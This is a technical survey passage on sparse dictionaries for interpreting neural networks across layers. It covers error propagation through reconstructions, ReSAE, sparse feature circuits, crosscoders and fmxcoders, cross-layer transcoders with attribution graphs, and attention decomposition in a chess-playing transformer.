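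In the language model Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction's share of the variance, $w$, is 0.964 in a middle layer and much lower in the final one. Suppose two SAEs, one trained on this middle layer and one on a layer where $w$ is 0.5, both reconstruct the dominant direction fully but leave 20% of the remaining variance unexplained. The reported error would be 0.7% for the first and 10% for the second. The first would look far better, although both miss the same share of the variance outside the dominant direction.

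### The same information in many dictionaries

The first Gemma Scope suite contains more than 30 million latents, but Lieberum and colleagues note that many of them probably overlap. The residual stream carries information forward from layer to layer, and each layer's SAE has to learn it again. The smallest residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B contain $26 \times 16{,}384 = 425{,}984$ latents. These could represent anywhere from 16,384 different features, if every latent has an equivalent in every other layer, to 425,984, if no latent has an equivalent in any other layer.

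Several results suggest that the overlap is large. Lawson and colleagues found that the activations of neighbouring layers point in similar directions, and that they are more similar in larger models. *ReSAE* reports that a linear formula predicts much of one selected layer's activations from those of an earlier one, although it predicts less the farther apart the layers are.

McDougall and colleagues found the same redundancy when they built multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones. They first took some latents from each layer, but many represented roughly the same concept. They then started from the earliest layer and, for each latent they chose there, excluded the most similar latents in later layers. They measured similarity as the dot product of the early latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder weights, which is how much the early latent's contribution would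 push up the later latent if it arrived unchanged.

Redundancy makes it hard to say how much a concept matters to the network. If each of 20 dictionaries has a latent for lamps, an analyst who adds up the effects of all 20 latents counts much the same information 20 times.

### Which latent continues which?

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the 500th latent in one layer has no special connection to the 500th in the next. The first and second Gemma Scope papers both list matching features between neighbouring layers as an open problem.

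The matching methods described earlier gave conflicting answers about the early layers, and their results also depend on the latents and the SAE settings. Balagansky and colleagues found that their method works best at a certain level of sparsity and becomes less accurate when more than 100 latents are active at once. Cho and colleagues scored how similar the written descriptions of matched latents were. Pairs with very similar directions averaged 0.682 and pairs with weak similarity only 0.157, so a strong geometric match tends to preserve meaning. But the strongest pairs were overwhelmingly latents for single tokens, such as the names "Cruz" and "Matt", so matching is most convincing for the simplest features.

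Looking for one-to-one matches between layers may also be a mistake. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains the dictionaries of neighbouring layers so that each latent corresponds to a small group of latents in the next layer. In GPT-2 Large, a latent for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. A latent for speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it. Other latents for attribution merged, and one for local syntax gradually lost its successor.

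The same study tried a simpler solution, in which an encoder shared between layers forces corresponding latents to have the same index. Latents with the same index could still represent different features, and sharing the encoder did not improve the correspondence between layers or help preserve the model's output.

### How errors travel through the network

An analyst could ignore the relations between dictionaries and run the network with every layer's activations replaced by their reconstructions. If the network still worked, the dictionaries would at least contain the information it needs. However, each reconstruction contains an error, and later layers transform that error before it reaches the output.

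Let $x_\ell$ be the activations after layer $\ell$ in the intact network, and let $F_\ell$ be the function that the layer computes, so that $x_\ell = F_\ell(x_{\ell-1})$. Now replace the activations after every layer with an SAE's reconstruction. Let $\delta_\ell$ be the resulting difference from the intact activations, and let $e_\ell$ be the error that the SAE at layer $\ell$ makes on the input it receives. If the difference entering layer $\ell$ is small, the layer's output is approximately

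$$F_\ell(x_{\ell-1} + \delta_{\ell-1}) \approx x_\ell + J_\ell\,\delta_{\ell-1}$$

$J_\ell$ is the layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes for a small change in each input. The SAE then adds its own error:

$$\delta_\ell \approx J_\ell\,\delta_{\ell-1} + e_\ell$$

The input to the first layer is unchanged, so $\delta_0 = 0$. Applying the formula once for each of the $L$ layers gives the error at the output:

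$$\delta_L \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} J_L J_{L-1} \cdots J_{\ell+1}\, e_\ell$$

Each layer's error passes through the Jacobians of all the layers after it, and the results add up. No layers follow the last one, so its error enters the sum unchanged.

Suppose that a three-layer network has one neuron per layer. Layer 2 doubles small changes and layer 3 triples them. If each SAE makes an error of 0.1, the output error is

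$$(3 \times 2 \times 0.1) + (3 \times 0.1) + 0.1 = 1.0$$

The first error is six times as large by the time it reaches the output. But if the second SAE's error is $-0.2$ instead, the output error is $0.6 - 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.1$, because the first two errors cancel. With many neurons, the direction of an error matters too, since a layer may amplify changes in one direction and remove them in another.

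In a transformer, each layer adds to the residual stream, so its Jacobian has the form $J_\ell = I + G_\ell$, where $G_\ell$ is the Jacobian of the layer's own contribution. The $I$ term carries an error forward even if the error doesn't affect what a later layer adds. This additive structure also helps explain why it matters where an SAE is placed. Lieberum and colleagues found that the unexplained share of variance was roughly the same for SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but that residual-stream SAEs raised the model's loss more than the others. They suggest that a single MLP or attention output is a small part of the stream, so even a large relative error in it changes the stream only slightly. For instance, if an MLP output is a tenth as large as the stream, a 20% error in it changes the stream by only 2%.

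The derivation assumes small errors and does not determine how large each $e_\ell$ will be. SAEs are trained on activations of the intact network, so when earlier layers run on reconstructions, a later SAE receives inputs unlike its training data and may reconstruct them poorly. It could also remove part of an earlier error if no latent matches that error. An experiment is needed to determine which effect is larger.

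### Training only on what is new

*ReSAE*, which Poduval and colleagues published in May 2026, describes one such experiment and a method for reducing the damage. As explained earlier, its SAEs learn only what a linear formula cannot predict from the previous selected layer. To get the full activations back, the method applies the same formula to the earlier reconstruction and adds the SAE's output:

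$$\hat h^{(2)} = A\,\hat h^{(1)} + c + \hat r^{(2)}$$

$A$ and $c$ are the fitted coefficients, and $\hat r^{(2)}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the unpredicted remainder. A third selected layer uses $\hat h^{(2)}$ in the same way.

This could help when several layers run on reconstructions, because an earlier error may shift the next SAE's input less. If the first reconstruction has an error $e$, the activations at the second selected layer shift by about $Je$, where $J$ is now the Jacobian across all the layers in between. An ordinary SAE's input shifts by the same amount. ReSAE first subtracts a prediction that has shifted by $Ae$, so its SAE's input shifts by only about $(J - A)e$ and stays closer to its training data. If $J$ is 6, $A$ is 5 and $e$ is 0.1, the input shifts by 0.1 instead of 0.6. The earlier error still remains in the output, because the formula then adds $Ae$ back.

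The researchers tested this on Pythia-1.4B, using dictionaries of 65,536 latents and varying the number of latents active per token, $k$, from 40 to 320. They replaced only layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, so the five layers between each replaced layer and the next kept computing as usual. Ordinary SAEs explained 82 to 90% of the variance, depending on $k$, and ReSAEs explained 78 to 86%. The ReSAE dictionaries were less redundant. At $k = 80$, the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its closest counterpart was 0.189, compared with 0.222 for ordinary SAEs.

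They measured the effect on the model's loss in two ways. In teacher-forced replacement, each SAE receives the activations of a separate, intact run. The intact model's loss was 2.260. With ReSAEs at $k = 320$, it rose to 2.398, so the probability of the right token typically fell by about 13%. ReSAEs gave a lower loss than ordinary SAEs at every value of $k$.

However, teacher forcing is a weak test of combining layers. If an ordinary SAE overwrites the whole residual stream at layer 18 with a reconstruction of the intact activations, it erases the effects of the replacements at layers 0, 6 and 12, so the result depends on layer 18 alone.

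In sequential replacement, each SAE receives activations that the earlier replacements have altered. This is closer to running the network on its dictionaries. Ordinary SAEs did better at very low $k$, and ReSAEs did better at $k = 160$ and $320$. Poduval and colleagues suggest that when the SAE is allowed too few active latents to represent the remainder, the linear formula cannot recover what it misses.

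Some of ReSAE's advantage at higher $k$ may come from using more latents rather than better ones. An ordinary SAE reconstructs layer 18 from $k$ latents. ReSAE's reconstruction also includes the contributions that the linear formulas carry forward from the other three layers, so it can use up to $4k$ latents.

In Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer model, the researchers replaced between four and seven layers with $k$ fixed at 160.

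| Rise in loss in Gemma-2-9B | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential replacement | 1.591–2.371 | 0.743–1.093 |

ReSAEs roughly halved the damage, but the remaining damage is severe. A loss increase of 0.743 cuts the typical probability of the right token by about half, and an increase of 1.093 cuts it by two thirds. Under teacher forcing, where the dictionaries receive intact activations, ReSAEs raised the loss by only 0.026 to 0.058. Most of the damage therefore comes from running the replacements one after another, and testing only on intact activations would greatly underestimate it. At least 35 of the 42 layers had no SAE in these tests, so the effect of replacing every layer remains unknown.

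At $k = 40$ in Pythia-1.4B, a classifier using the five most informative latents was right 87.9% of the time with ReSAEs and 84.9% with ordinary SAEs. But ordinary SAEs usually did better when the researchers tried to remove a misleading attribute by deleting latents. Deleting ReSAE latents in several layers together may also remove information the task needs.

### Do errors multiply?

One might expect errors in successive layers to compound, so that replacing four layers does more harm than the four separate replacements added together. Poduval and colleagues tested this with a measure they call overinteraction. If $CE(S)$ is the loss with a set of layers $S$ replaced and $CE(\emptyset)$ is the loss of the intact model, the damage and the overinteraction are

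$$\Delta_S = CE(S) - CE(\emptyset), \qquad OI(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\{\ell\}}$$

A positive value means the joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages, zero means the two are equal, and a negative value means the joint damage is smaller.

In the sequential test on Pythia-1.4B, ordinary SAEs had large negative values, especially at low $k$. Replacing all four layers did less damage than expected from the four single-layer results. It is therefore too simple to say that errors multiply, even though the Jacobians along each error's path are multiplied together.

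In the three-layer example, the overinteraction can be positive or negative. Suppose the loss rises by the square of the output error. When all three SAEs make errors of 0.1, the separate output errors are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the separate damages add up to $0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46$. The joint damage is $1.0^2 = 1$, so the overinteraction is 0.54. If the second error is $-0.2$ and the other two stay at 0.1, the separate damages add up to 0.73 but the joint damage is only 0.01, so the overinteraction is $-0.72$.

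The overinteraction can be negative even if no errors cancel. Suppose four dictionaries all lack a latent for the same feature, and losing that feature raises the loss by 0.5. Replacing any one of the four layers then raises the loss by 0.5. Replacing all four also raises it by 0.5, because the first replacement already loses the feature. The overinteraction is $0.5 - 2.0 = -1.5$. This explanation would fit the redundancy between layers, but we can't distinguish it from cancellation using this measure alone.

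ReSAEs had overinteraction values much closer to zero from $k = 80$ upwards. Single-layer tests therefore predict their joint effect better, but a value near zero doesn't mean the damage is small. Four replacements that each raise the loss by 0.5 and together raise it by 2.0 have an overinteraction of zero, yet they do more harm than the four dictionaries in the last example. In Pythia-1.4B, ReSAEs were closer to zero at $k = 80$, but they didn't beat ordinary SAEs on loss until $k = 160$.

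### Keeping the errors in the account

An alternative is to leave the network's activations intact and include the unexplained part of each layer in the explanation. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activations at each site as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$, $v_i$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the SAE fails to rebuild. Because the error is part of the sum, the total is exactly $x$. The network's output doesn't change, and every later layer receives its usual input.

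Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They then treated the network as a graph whose nodes are the SAE latents and SAE errors at each token. A sparse feature circuit is the part of this graph that matters most for a chosen behaviour.

To find it, the researchers measure how much each node affects a number $m$ computed from the model's output. In one example, $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is", and the two inputs are "The teacher" and "The teachers". The effect of a node is the change in $m$ when the model processes the first input but the node takes its value from the second. Testing every node separately would be too slow, so the simplest version of the method estimates the effect as

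$$\nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

where $a_{\text{clean}}$ and $a_{\text{patch}}$ are the node's values on the first and second inputs. The gradient $\nabla_a m$ measures how sensitive $m$ is to the node. It contains the Jacobians of the later layers, as the formula for output error does, so one calculation puts latents and errors on the same scale. This version underestimates the effect of some nodes in the earliest layers. Marks and colleagues therefore combined gradients from ten points between the two values.

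They tested the circuits on sentences in which the model has to choose a singular or plural verb. To score a circuit, they set every node outside it to its average value and calculated

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the result with the circuit intact, $m(M)$ the result for the full model, and $m(\emptyset)$ the result with every node at its average. They call this score faithfulness, but it measures only the share of the model's performance that the circuit preserves. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas a circuit of ordinary neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The scores leave out the first two layers, whose components mostly handle specific words and may not carry over to new sentences.

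Counting nodes makes the circuits look smaller than they are, because an error node is a whole list of activations rather than a single number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes cannot be compared fairly with neurons, so they also scored the circuits with error nodes removed. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited its best performance, while removing only the attention and MLP errors did less harm. The model depended on the errors even though they made up only 1 to 15% of the variance at each site.

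A circuit that a person can read in full may explain less of the behaviour. For verbs that follow a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", the researchers raised the threshold to keep the graph small enough to label by hand. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a score of 0.21. Some of its latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the start of the clause.

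Partial circuits can still be useful. In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise professions, using data in which gender perfectly predicted the answer. They examined its circuit and removed the latents that a person judged irrelevant to the task. Accuracy on data without that correlation rose from 61.9% to 88.5%.

The choice of SAE affects how far an analyst can trust the nodes. Marks and colleagues used SAEs that penalise the sizes of their latents. Circuits built from SAEs that only limit the number of active latents need more caution. Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents in those SAEs often do not reappear in another training run.

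*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) uses the same method and draws latents as rectangles and errors as triangles, with darker shading for stronger effects. A reader can see which parts of the behaviour are still unexplained. Marks and colleagues noticed that with better SAEs, a smaller share of the total effect passed through error nodes, and suggested that this share could measure SAE quality. In a network with an SAE at every layer, the same measure could show which layers' errors matter most to a given behaviour.

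## Can one set of features describe all layers?

One dictionary can cover several layers instead of each layer having its own. A single latent can then represent a feature across those layers, which removes the need to match latents between layers afterwards. A joint dictionary can also capture features that no single layer represents cleanly.

Such features arise from cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each compute part of a feature. This is possible in a transformer because the MLP blocks all add their outputs to the same residual stream, so two blocks can act like one larger block. For example, two blocks might write along the same direction, with the first adding $f_1 + f_2$ and the second adding $f_1 - f_2$, where each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). Together they add $2f_1$, which depends only on the first feature. But the first block's output is 1 when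 either feature is present alone, so an SAE trained on that output cannot tell those two cases apart, and separating the features on every input requires both blocks' outputs.

### Crosscoders

Lindsey and co-workers introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to find features that span layers. It is a sparse dictionary whose latents read from several layers and rebuild all of them. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, give the equations as

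$$z = S\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} E_\ell^{\top} x_\ell + b\Big)\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = D_\ell\, z + b_\ell$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ for one token, $E_\ell$ and $D_\ell$ are that layer's encoder and decoder weights, and $b$ and $b_\ell$ are constants. The function $S$ keeps only the largest latents. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, averaged over the layers.

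In the two-block example, a crosscoder can separate the features perfectly, even when both are present. It can compute $f_1$ as half the sum of the two outputs and $f_2$ as half their difference.

Each token has one list of latents, but every latent has its own direction at each layer. A feature can therefore change direction from layer to layer and still have a single latent. The single SAE that Lawson and colleagues trained on all layers did not allow this, because it used the same directions at every layer.

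The crosscoder in these equations is acausal because a latent can read from layer 20 and help rebuild layer 2, even though information flows only forwards in the network. This is acceptable for listing features, but it cannot show the order in which the network computes them. In a causal crosscoder, each latent reads from one layer and rebuilds only that layer or later ones. With this restriction, the crosscoder can miss cross-layer superposition. In the example, a latent that reads only the first block's output cannot separate the two features, no matter how many later layers it helps rebuild.

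### Where latents read and where they write

A crosscoder can reach a low training loss without finding features that span layers. The loss measures error separately at each layer and does not require a latent to represent the same property at every layer.

To see how often latents really draw on several layers, Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on the residual stream at eight middle layers of four language models. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents, with an average of 64 active per token. The researchers first measured how evenly each latent writes to the layers. If $N_\ell$ is the length of the latent's decoder direction at layer $\ell$, its norm coherence is

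$$c = \frac{\sum_\ell N_\ell}{\max_\ell N_\ell}$$

The score is 1 if the latent writes to one layer only and 8 if it writes equally to all eight.

They then measured how much each latent depends on what it reads. They set one layer's activations to zero at the crosscoder's input, left the other seven unchanged, and recorded the relative change in the latent's activation:

$$S_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\frac{z(x) - z(M_\ell x)}{z(x) + \epsilon}\right|\,\right]$$

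$M_\ell$ stands for zeroing layer $\ell$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Replacing $N_\ell$ with $S_\ell$ in the first formula gives the functional coherence.

In Pythia-410M, the average norm coherence was above 7, but the average functional coherence was only about 2. A latent can score about 2 even when more than two layers affect it. For example, if zeroing one layer changes a latent's activation by 80% and zeroing each of the other seven changes it by 10%, the score is $1.5 / 0.8 \approx 1.9$.

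The two scores measure different things, namely where a latent writes and where it reads. If the residual stream carries a feature unchanged through eight layers, a latent needs to read it only once to rebuild it at every layer. Low functional coherence is therefore compatible with a feature that persists, so this gap doesn't necessarily show a failure to learn cross-layer features, although Demou and colleagues treat it as one.

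The inputs that latents respond to are better evidence of a problem. In an improved crosscoder for Gemma-2-2B, example latents with a functional coherence near 7 responded to US states and cities, to negative words such as "regret" and "failure", or to verbs of advocacy such as "lobbying". Example latents with a score of 1.0 responded to digits, closing brackets and fragments of words. Norm coherence was between 5.5 and 7.4 in both groups, so the decoder weights alone would not have distinguished them.

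### A shared basis and random masking

The improved version, called an fmxcoder, ties the weights of different layers together. It treats the encoder as a three-way table, with one entry for each dimension $j$ of the stream, latent $i$ and layer $\ell$, and computes each entry from three small matrices:

$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}(A_j B_i C_\ell)$$

$\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of the product. Each layer has one matrix $C_\ell$, which all latents share. If every matrix were a single number, all latents would have the same relative strength across layers. Larger matrices let this pattern differ between latents, but the patterns are still built from shared parts. The decoder has the same structure.

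The other change is random masking. During training, each layer's activations have a 5% chance of being set to zero before they reach the encoder, but the fmxcoder must still rebuild the original activations of all eight layers. At least one layer is masked for about a third of tokens. A latent that depends on a single layer fails whenever that layer is masked, so training favours latents that draw on several layers.

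To compare the dictionaries, Demou and colleagues used latents to classify text by properties such as profession, topic, language and sentiment. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. The table gives averages over six tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| F1 | Single-layer SAE | Crosscoder | fmxcoder, no masking | fmxcoder, masking |
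|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Both versions also reduced the crosscoder's squared error by about 25–50%. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the error was still higher than that of single-layer SAEs.

The paper's headline gain of 10–30 points in F1 comes from the version without masking. The masked version gained 6–24 points, but it was the only one to raise functional coherence, which roughly doubled in Pythia-410M. The dictionary that classifies text best therefore differs from the one whose latents draw on the most layers, so better classification is not evidence that the cross-layer problem is solved.

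Demou and colleagues also used a language model to judge what each latent responds to. In Gemma-2-2B, this identified 405 latents with a shared meaning in the crosscoder and 3,319 in the masked fmxcoder. The improvement is large, but 3,319 latents are still only 20% of the dictionary, and they warn that the language model's judgments are not always reliable. The main results also come from one training run per model and cover only eight middle layers, so it is uncertain how the method would perform over a network's full depth.

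### Transcoders

Crosscoders describe what activations contain, but an analyst also needs to know how each layer computes its output. An MLP block is hard to trace because its output depends on many neurons that each respond nonlinearly to a mixture of inputs. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for the block. It predicts the block's output from its input, using a few latents that people can hope to interpret.

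Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, write the standard form, which covers one layer at a time, as

$$z_\ell = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{m}_\ell = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell} z_\ell + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the input to the MLP block, $\hat{m}_\ell$ is the predicted output, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most latents to zero. An SAE looks similar, but it tries to return the same activations it received.

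Transcoders at different layers still duplicate one another. If layer 3 detects a lamp and the next seven MLP blocks each strengthen that signal, eight transcoders may each need a lamp latent. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this by letting a latent write to later layers as well as its own. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell'$ is

$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

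where $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'}$ contains the directions that latents at layer $\ell$ add at layer $\ell'$. One lamp latent at layer 3 can now supply all eight contributions. Because latents never write backwards, this is a type of causal crosscoder, trained to predict MLP outputs.

The shorter description can leave out real steps. For example, layer 7 might add lamp information only in response to something layer 5 added. A cross-layer transcoder can predict the same output with a direct connection from layer 3 to layer 7. Its training objective rewards accurate outputs, so the direct connection and the true sequence of steps score equally well as long as the signals always occur together.

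### Following one prompt

Ameisen and co-workers at Anthropic introduced cross-layer transcoders in 2025 as part of circuit tracing, a method that aims to show which latents led a model to produce a particular token. Draye and colleagues demonstrate an open-source version on GPT-2 with the prompt *The opposite of "large" is*.

The analysis begins with a replacement model, in which the cross-layer transcoder replaces every MLP block. If the transcoder is imperfect, this model may give a different answer from the original. Circuit tracing therefore corrects it for the prompt being analyzed, adding the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction at every layer and token. These differences are error terms, like those Marks and colleagues kept in their circuits, and they make the corrected model's output match GPT-2's exactly.

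The analyst also records GPT-2's attention patterns on the prompt and holds them fixed. An attention pattern determines how much each token receives from every earlier token. With the patterns and the remaining nonlinear steps frozen, signals travel linearly from one latent to the next, and the direct effect of a source latent $s$ on a target latent $t$ is

$$a_{s \to t} = g_t^{\top} J\, f_s$$

Here $f_s$ is the vector that the source adds to the stream, $J$ is the Jacobian from that point to the target's input, and $g_t$ is the target's encoder direction. If the source writes to several layers, the effects add up.

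In an invented example of how these effects explain an activation, a latent for the answer "small" has an activation of 2.0 at the last token. A latent for "large" contributes 1.2, a latent for "opposite" contributes 0.9, error terms contribute 0.3, and the "small" latent's own constant subtracts 0.4. The error terms make up one eighth of the contributions before the constant, and nobody knows what that part represents.

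Repeating this for every active latent produces an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, active latents, error terms and possible output tokens, and its edges are the direct effects. The full graph is too large to read, so a program removes nodes and edges with little influence on the answer. Analysts can then group related latents and test the result by changing latents in the original model. Draye and colleagues note that graphs from per-layer transcoders can still reach hundreds of nodes, partly because of duplicates.

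Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. Graph completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from latents and tokens, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the answer that travels along paths without error terms. It is usually lower than graph completeness because a path can meet an error term at any step. If 5% of every node's input comes from error terms, 81% of the influence on a four-step path avoids them.

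The GPT-2 graph for the "large" prompt has a replacement score of 0.77. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 across GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, and say this reproduces the behaviour of existing closed-source versions. The graph includes corrections that force the replacement model to agree with the original, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that the two give the same answer on 80% of prompts. Testing agreement requires running the replacement model without the corrections.

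### What one graph leaves out

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, and the model may represent a lot that has no effect on that output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and continues "The platform". The model may predict "removed" next, but a graph for this word doesn't directly explain how the model recognised the message as toxic.

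They changed the target of the graph from a token to a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from the activations $x$. Its score is $\theta^{\top}x$, where $\theta$ is the direction for the concept. For each prompt, they compared a graph that explains the probe's score with one that explains the next token, then removed the latents found in only one of the graphs.

In Gemma-2-2B, removing the latents found only in the toxicity probe's graph reduced the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token on any prompt. Removing those found only in the token's graph changed the token on every prompt but barely affected the toxicity score. A person who read only the token's graph would therefore miss latents that strongly affect the model's representation of toxicity.

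The separation was weaker for truthfulness. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the probe's own latents lowered the truthfulness score by 29% and changed the next token on a quarter of prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B, it had almost no effect on the score. Someone also has to choose the concept before using the probe method, so it can reveal what a token graph omits only if they already suspect what is missing.

### Replacing every MLP block in a vision transformer

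In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) ran networks on transcoders without correcting the transcoders' errors. They used the image part of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. This part divides an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and adds a token that summarises the whole image. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the final summary with the names of the possible classes.

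Chatzoudis and colleagues trained transcoders on the intact 12-layer network, then used them to replace a growing number of MLP blocks, starting with the last ones. Each replacement changed the inputs to later layers, so errors could build up as in the sequential tests of ReSAE. The table gives classification accuracy for the version with larger patches, with 128 latents active per token at each layer.

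| MLP blocks replaced | CIFAR-100, per-layer | CIFAR-100, cross-layer | ImageNet-100, per-layer | ImageNet-100, cross-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 61.65 | 80.42 | 80.42 |
| Last 5 | 61.10 | 62.08 | 80.02 | 80.44 |
| Last 9 | 56.16 | 54.84 | 76.54 | 75.36 |
| All 12 | 53.89 | 51.12 | 70.10 | 68.90 |

Replacing the last five blocks did almost no harm, but replacing all 12 with cross-layer transcoders lowered performance by more than 10 percentage points on both datasets. Cross-layer transcoders did slightly worse than per-layer ones when they replaced nine or more blocks. Their advantage here is in separating each output into contributions from different layers, not in imitating the network better.

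Those contributions suggest that the extra connections did not help because they had little to add for most tokens. For image patches, each layer's own latents supplied most of its reconstructed output. Only the summary token drew heavily on many earlier layers.

The damage also depends on the network and on how the transcoder limits its latents. In a version of CLIP with smaller patches, full replacement lowered ImageNet-100 accuracy from 84.34% to 80.94% with 128 active latents, and to 83.12% when the transcoder instead learned an activation threshold for each latent. The second result is close to the original, but accuracy can stay high even if the network's internal computation has changed considerably, because a photograph is classified correctly as long as the correct class remains the best match.

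When the researchers replaced the MLP blocks for the summary token alone, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the original, even with all 12 layers replaced. This test is much easier because the original blocks still processed every patch, and attention could still pass their results to the summary token. All these experiments kept the original attention layers, so "all layers replaced" refers only to the MLP blocks.

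### Decomposing attention

Circuit tracing also leaves much of attention unexplained. Because it freezes attention patterns, its graphs can show that information about "large" reached the last token of the prompt, but not why the model attended to "large". In many tasks, choosing which earlier word to use may be the most interesting part of the computation.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced attention with sparse units as well. They studied Leela Chess Zero, a network that plays at grandmaster level even without searching future moves. The version they used has 15 layers and treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. They trained transcoders for its MLP blocks and low-rank sparse attention modules, or Lorsas, for its attention layers.

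An ordinary attention head uses one pattern to move many numbers between tokens, so it can carry several unrelated features at once. A Lorsa contains a large dictionary of simpler heads, each of which moves a single number. For unit $h$, the activation at square $i$ is

$$z_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h\, (w_V^h)^{\top} x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the list of activations at square $j$, $w_V^h$ is the direction that the unit reads, and $A_{ij}^h$ is the weight that square $i$ gives to square $j$. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one square, so an analyst can see where the information came from. Every layer has 16,384 such units, of which 30 are active at each square.

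In one position, White could checkmate by moving the queen to h7, with support from a bishop on d3. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues found Lorsa units in layers 1, 7 and 8 that all carried information about the bishop's control from d3 to h7. Cutting that connection in all three units lowered the probability of the checkmating move to 23.4%.

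Removing any one of these units had little effect, which the researchers interpret as cross-layer superposition. Another possible explanation is that the units carry much the same information. Subtracting double each unit's contribution reduced the probability of the winning move to 0.7%, but this leaves the opposite signal in the stream, so the drop overstates how much the network normally relies on the units.

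The same method also suggested why the network undervalued the checkmate. Removing a first-layer latent that detects White's pawn on g2 raised the probability of the winning move to 90.6%, and taking the pawn itself off the board raised it to 91.7%. These similar results are good evidence that the latent represents the pawn. Lin and colleagues traced the effect to later features that represent whether White's pieces are safe, and concluded that the network placed too much weight on defence.

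Three chess players rated how consistently units responded to the same pattern, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder latents averaged 4.15, Lorsa units 3.73 and ordinary MLP neurons 2.05. The transcoders and Lorsas were less impressive as copies of the original layers. They explained more than 60% of the variance at every layer, but the Lorsas were noticeably weaker in the middle of the network. The analysis of individual positions used the original network rather than these copies, changing selected features, sometimes several together, and measuring the effect.

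Lorsas also don't fully explain why a unit attends to a particular square, because the weight $A_{ij}^h$ still comes from comparing the full activations at two squares. The method shows which square supplied the information and what kind it was, but not which features made the two squares match.

### Training latents to predict the next layer's latents

Cross-layer dictionaries learn which latents help reconstruct activations at several layers. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* instead keeps a separate dictionary for each layer and directly trains the connections between these dictionaries.

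The method starts with the last layer and works backwards. At layer $t$, an encoder turns the stream into a list of latents $z^{(t)}$, and a decoder uses them to predict the stream at the next layer. The next layer's encoder, which is already trained, then turns this prediction into latents $\hat{z}^{(t+1)}$. Training minimises

$$\lVert \hat{z}^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)} \rVert_2^2$$

where $z^{(t+1)}$ are the latents for the true activations. The last layer has no successor, so its latents learn to reproduce the model's output probabilities instead.

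To see whether each latent has a few clear successors, the researchers calculated how strongly its decoder direction would activate every latent in the next layer. In GPT-2 Large, the five strongest connections accounted for 54.5% of the total with sparse-to-sparse learning, 37.4% with crosscoders, 34.4% with cross-layer transcoders and 23.1% with SAEs. The researchers acknowledge that this concentration is partly what the training objective rewards.

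A small test of meaning provides more independent support. One language model described 50 latents and their strongest successors, and another judged whether each pair referred to the same concept. With sparse-to-sparse training, the descriptions agreed for 72% of the pairs, compared with 48% for SAEs trained to preserve the model's output. The other 28% seemed to link different concepts, either because the connection was wrong or because the network could be turning one concept into another.

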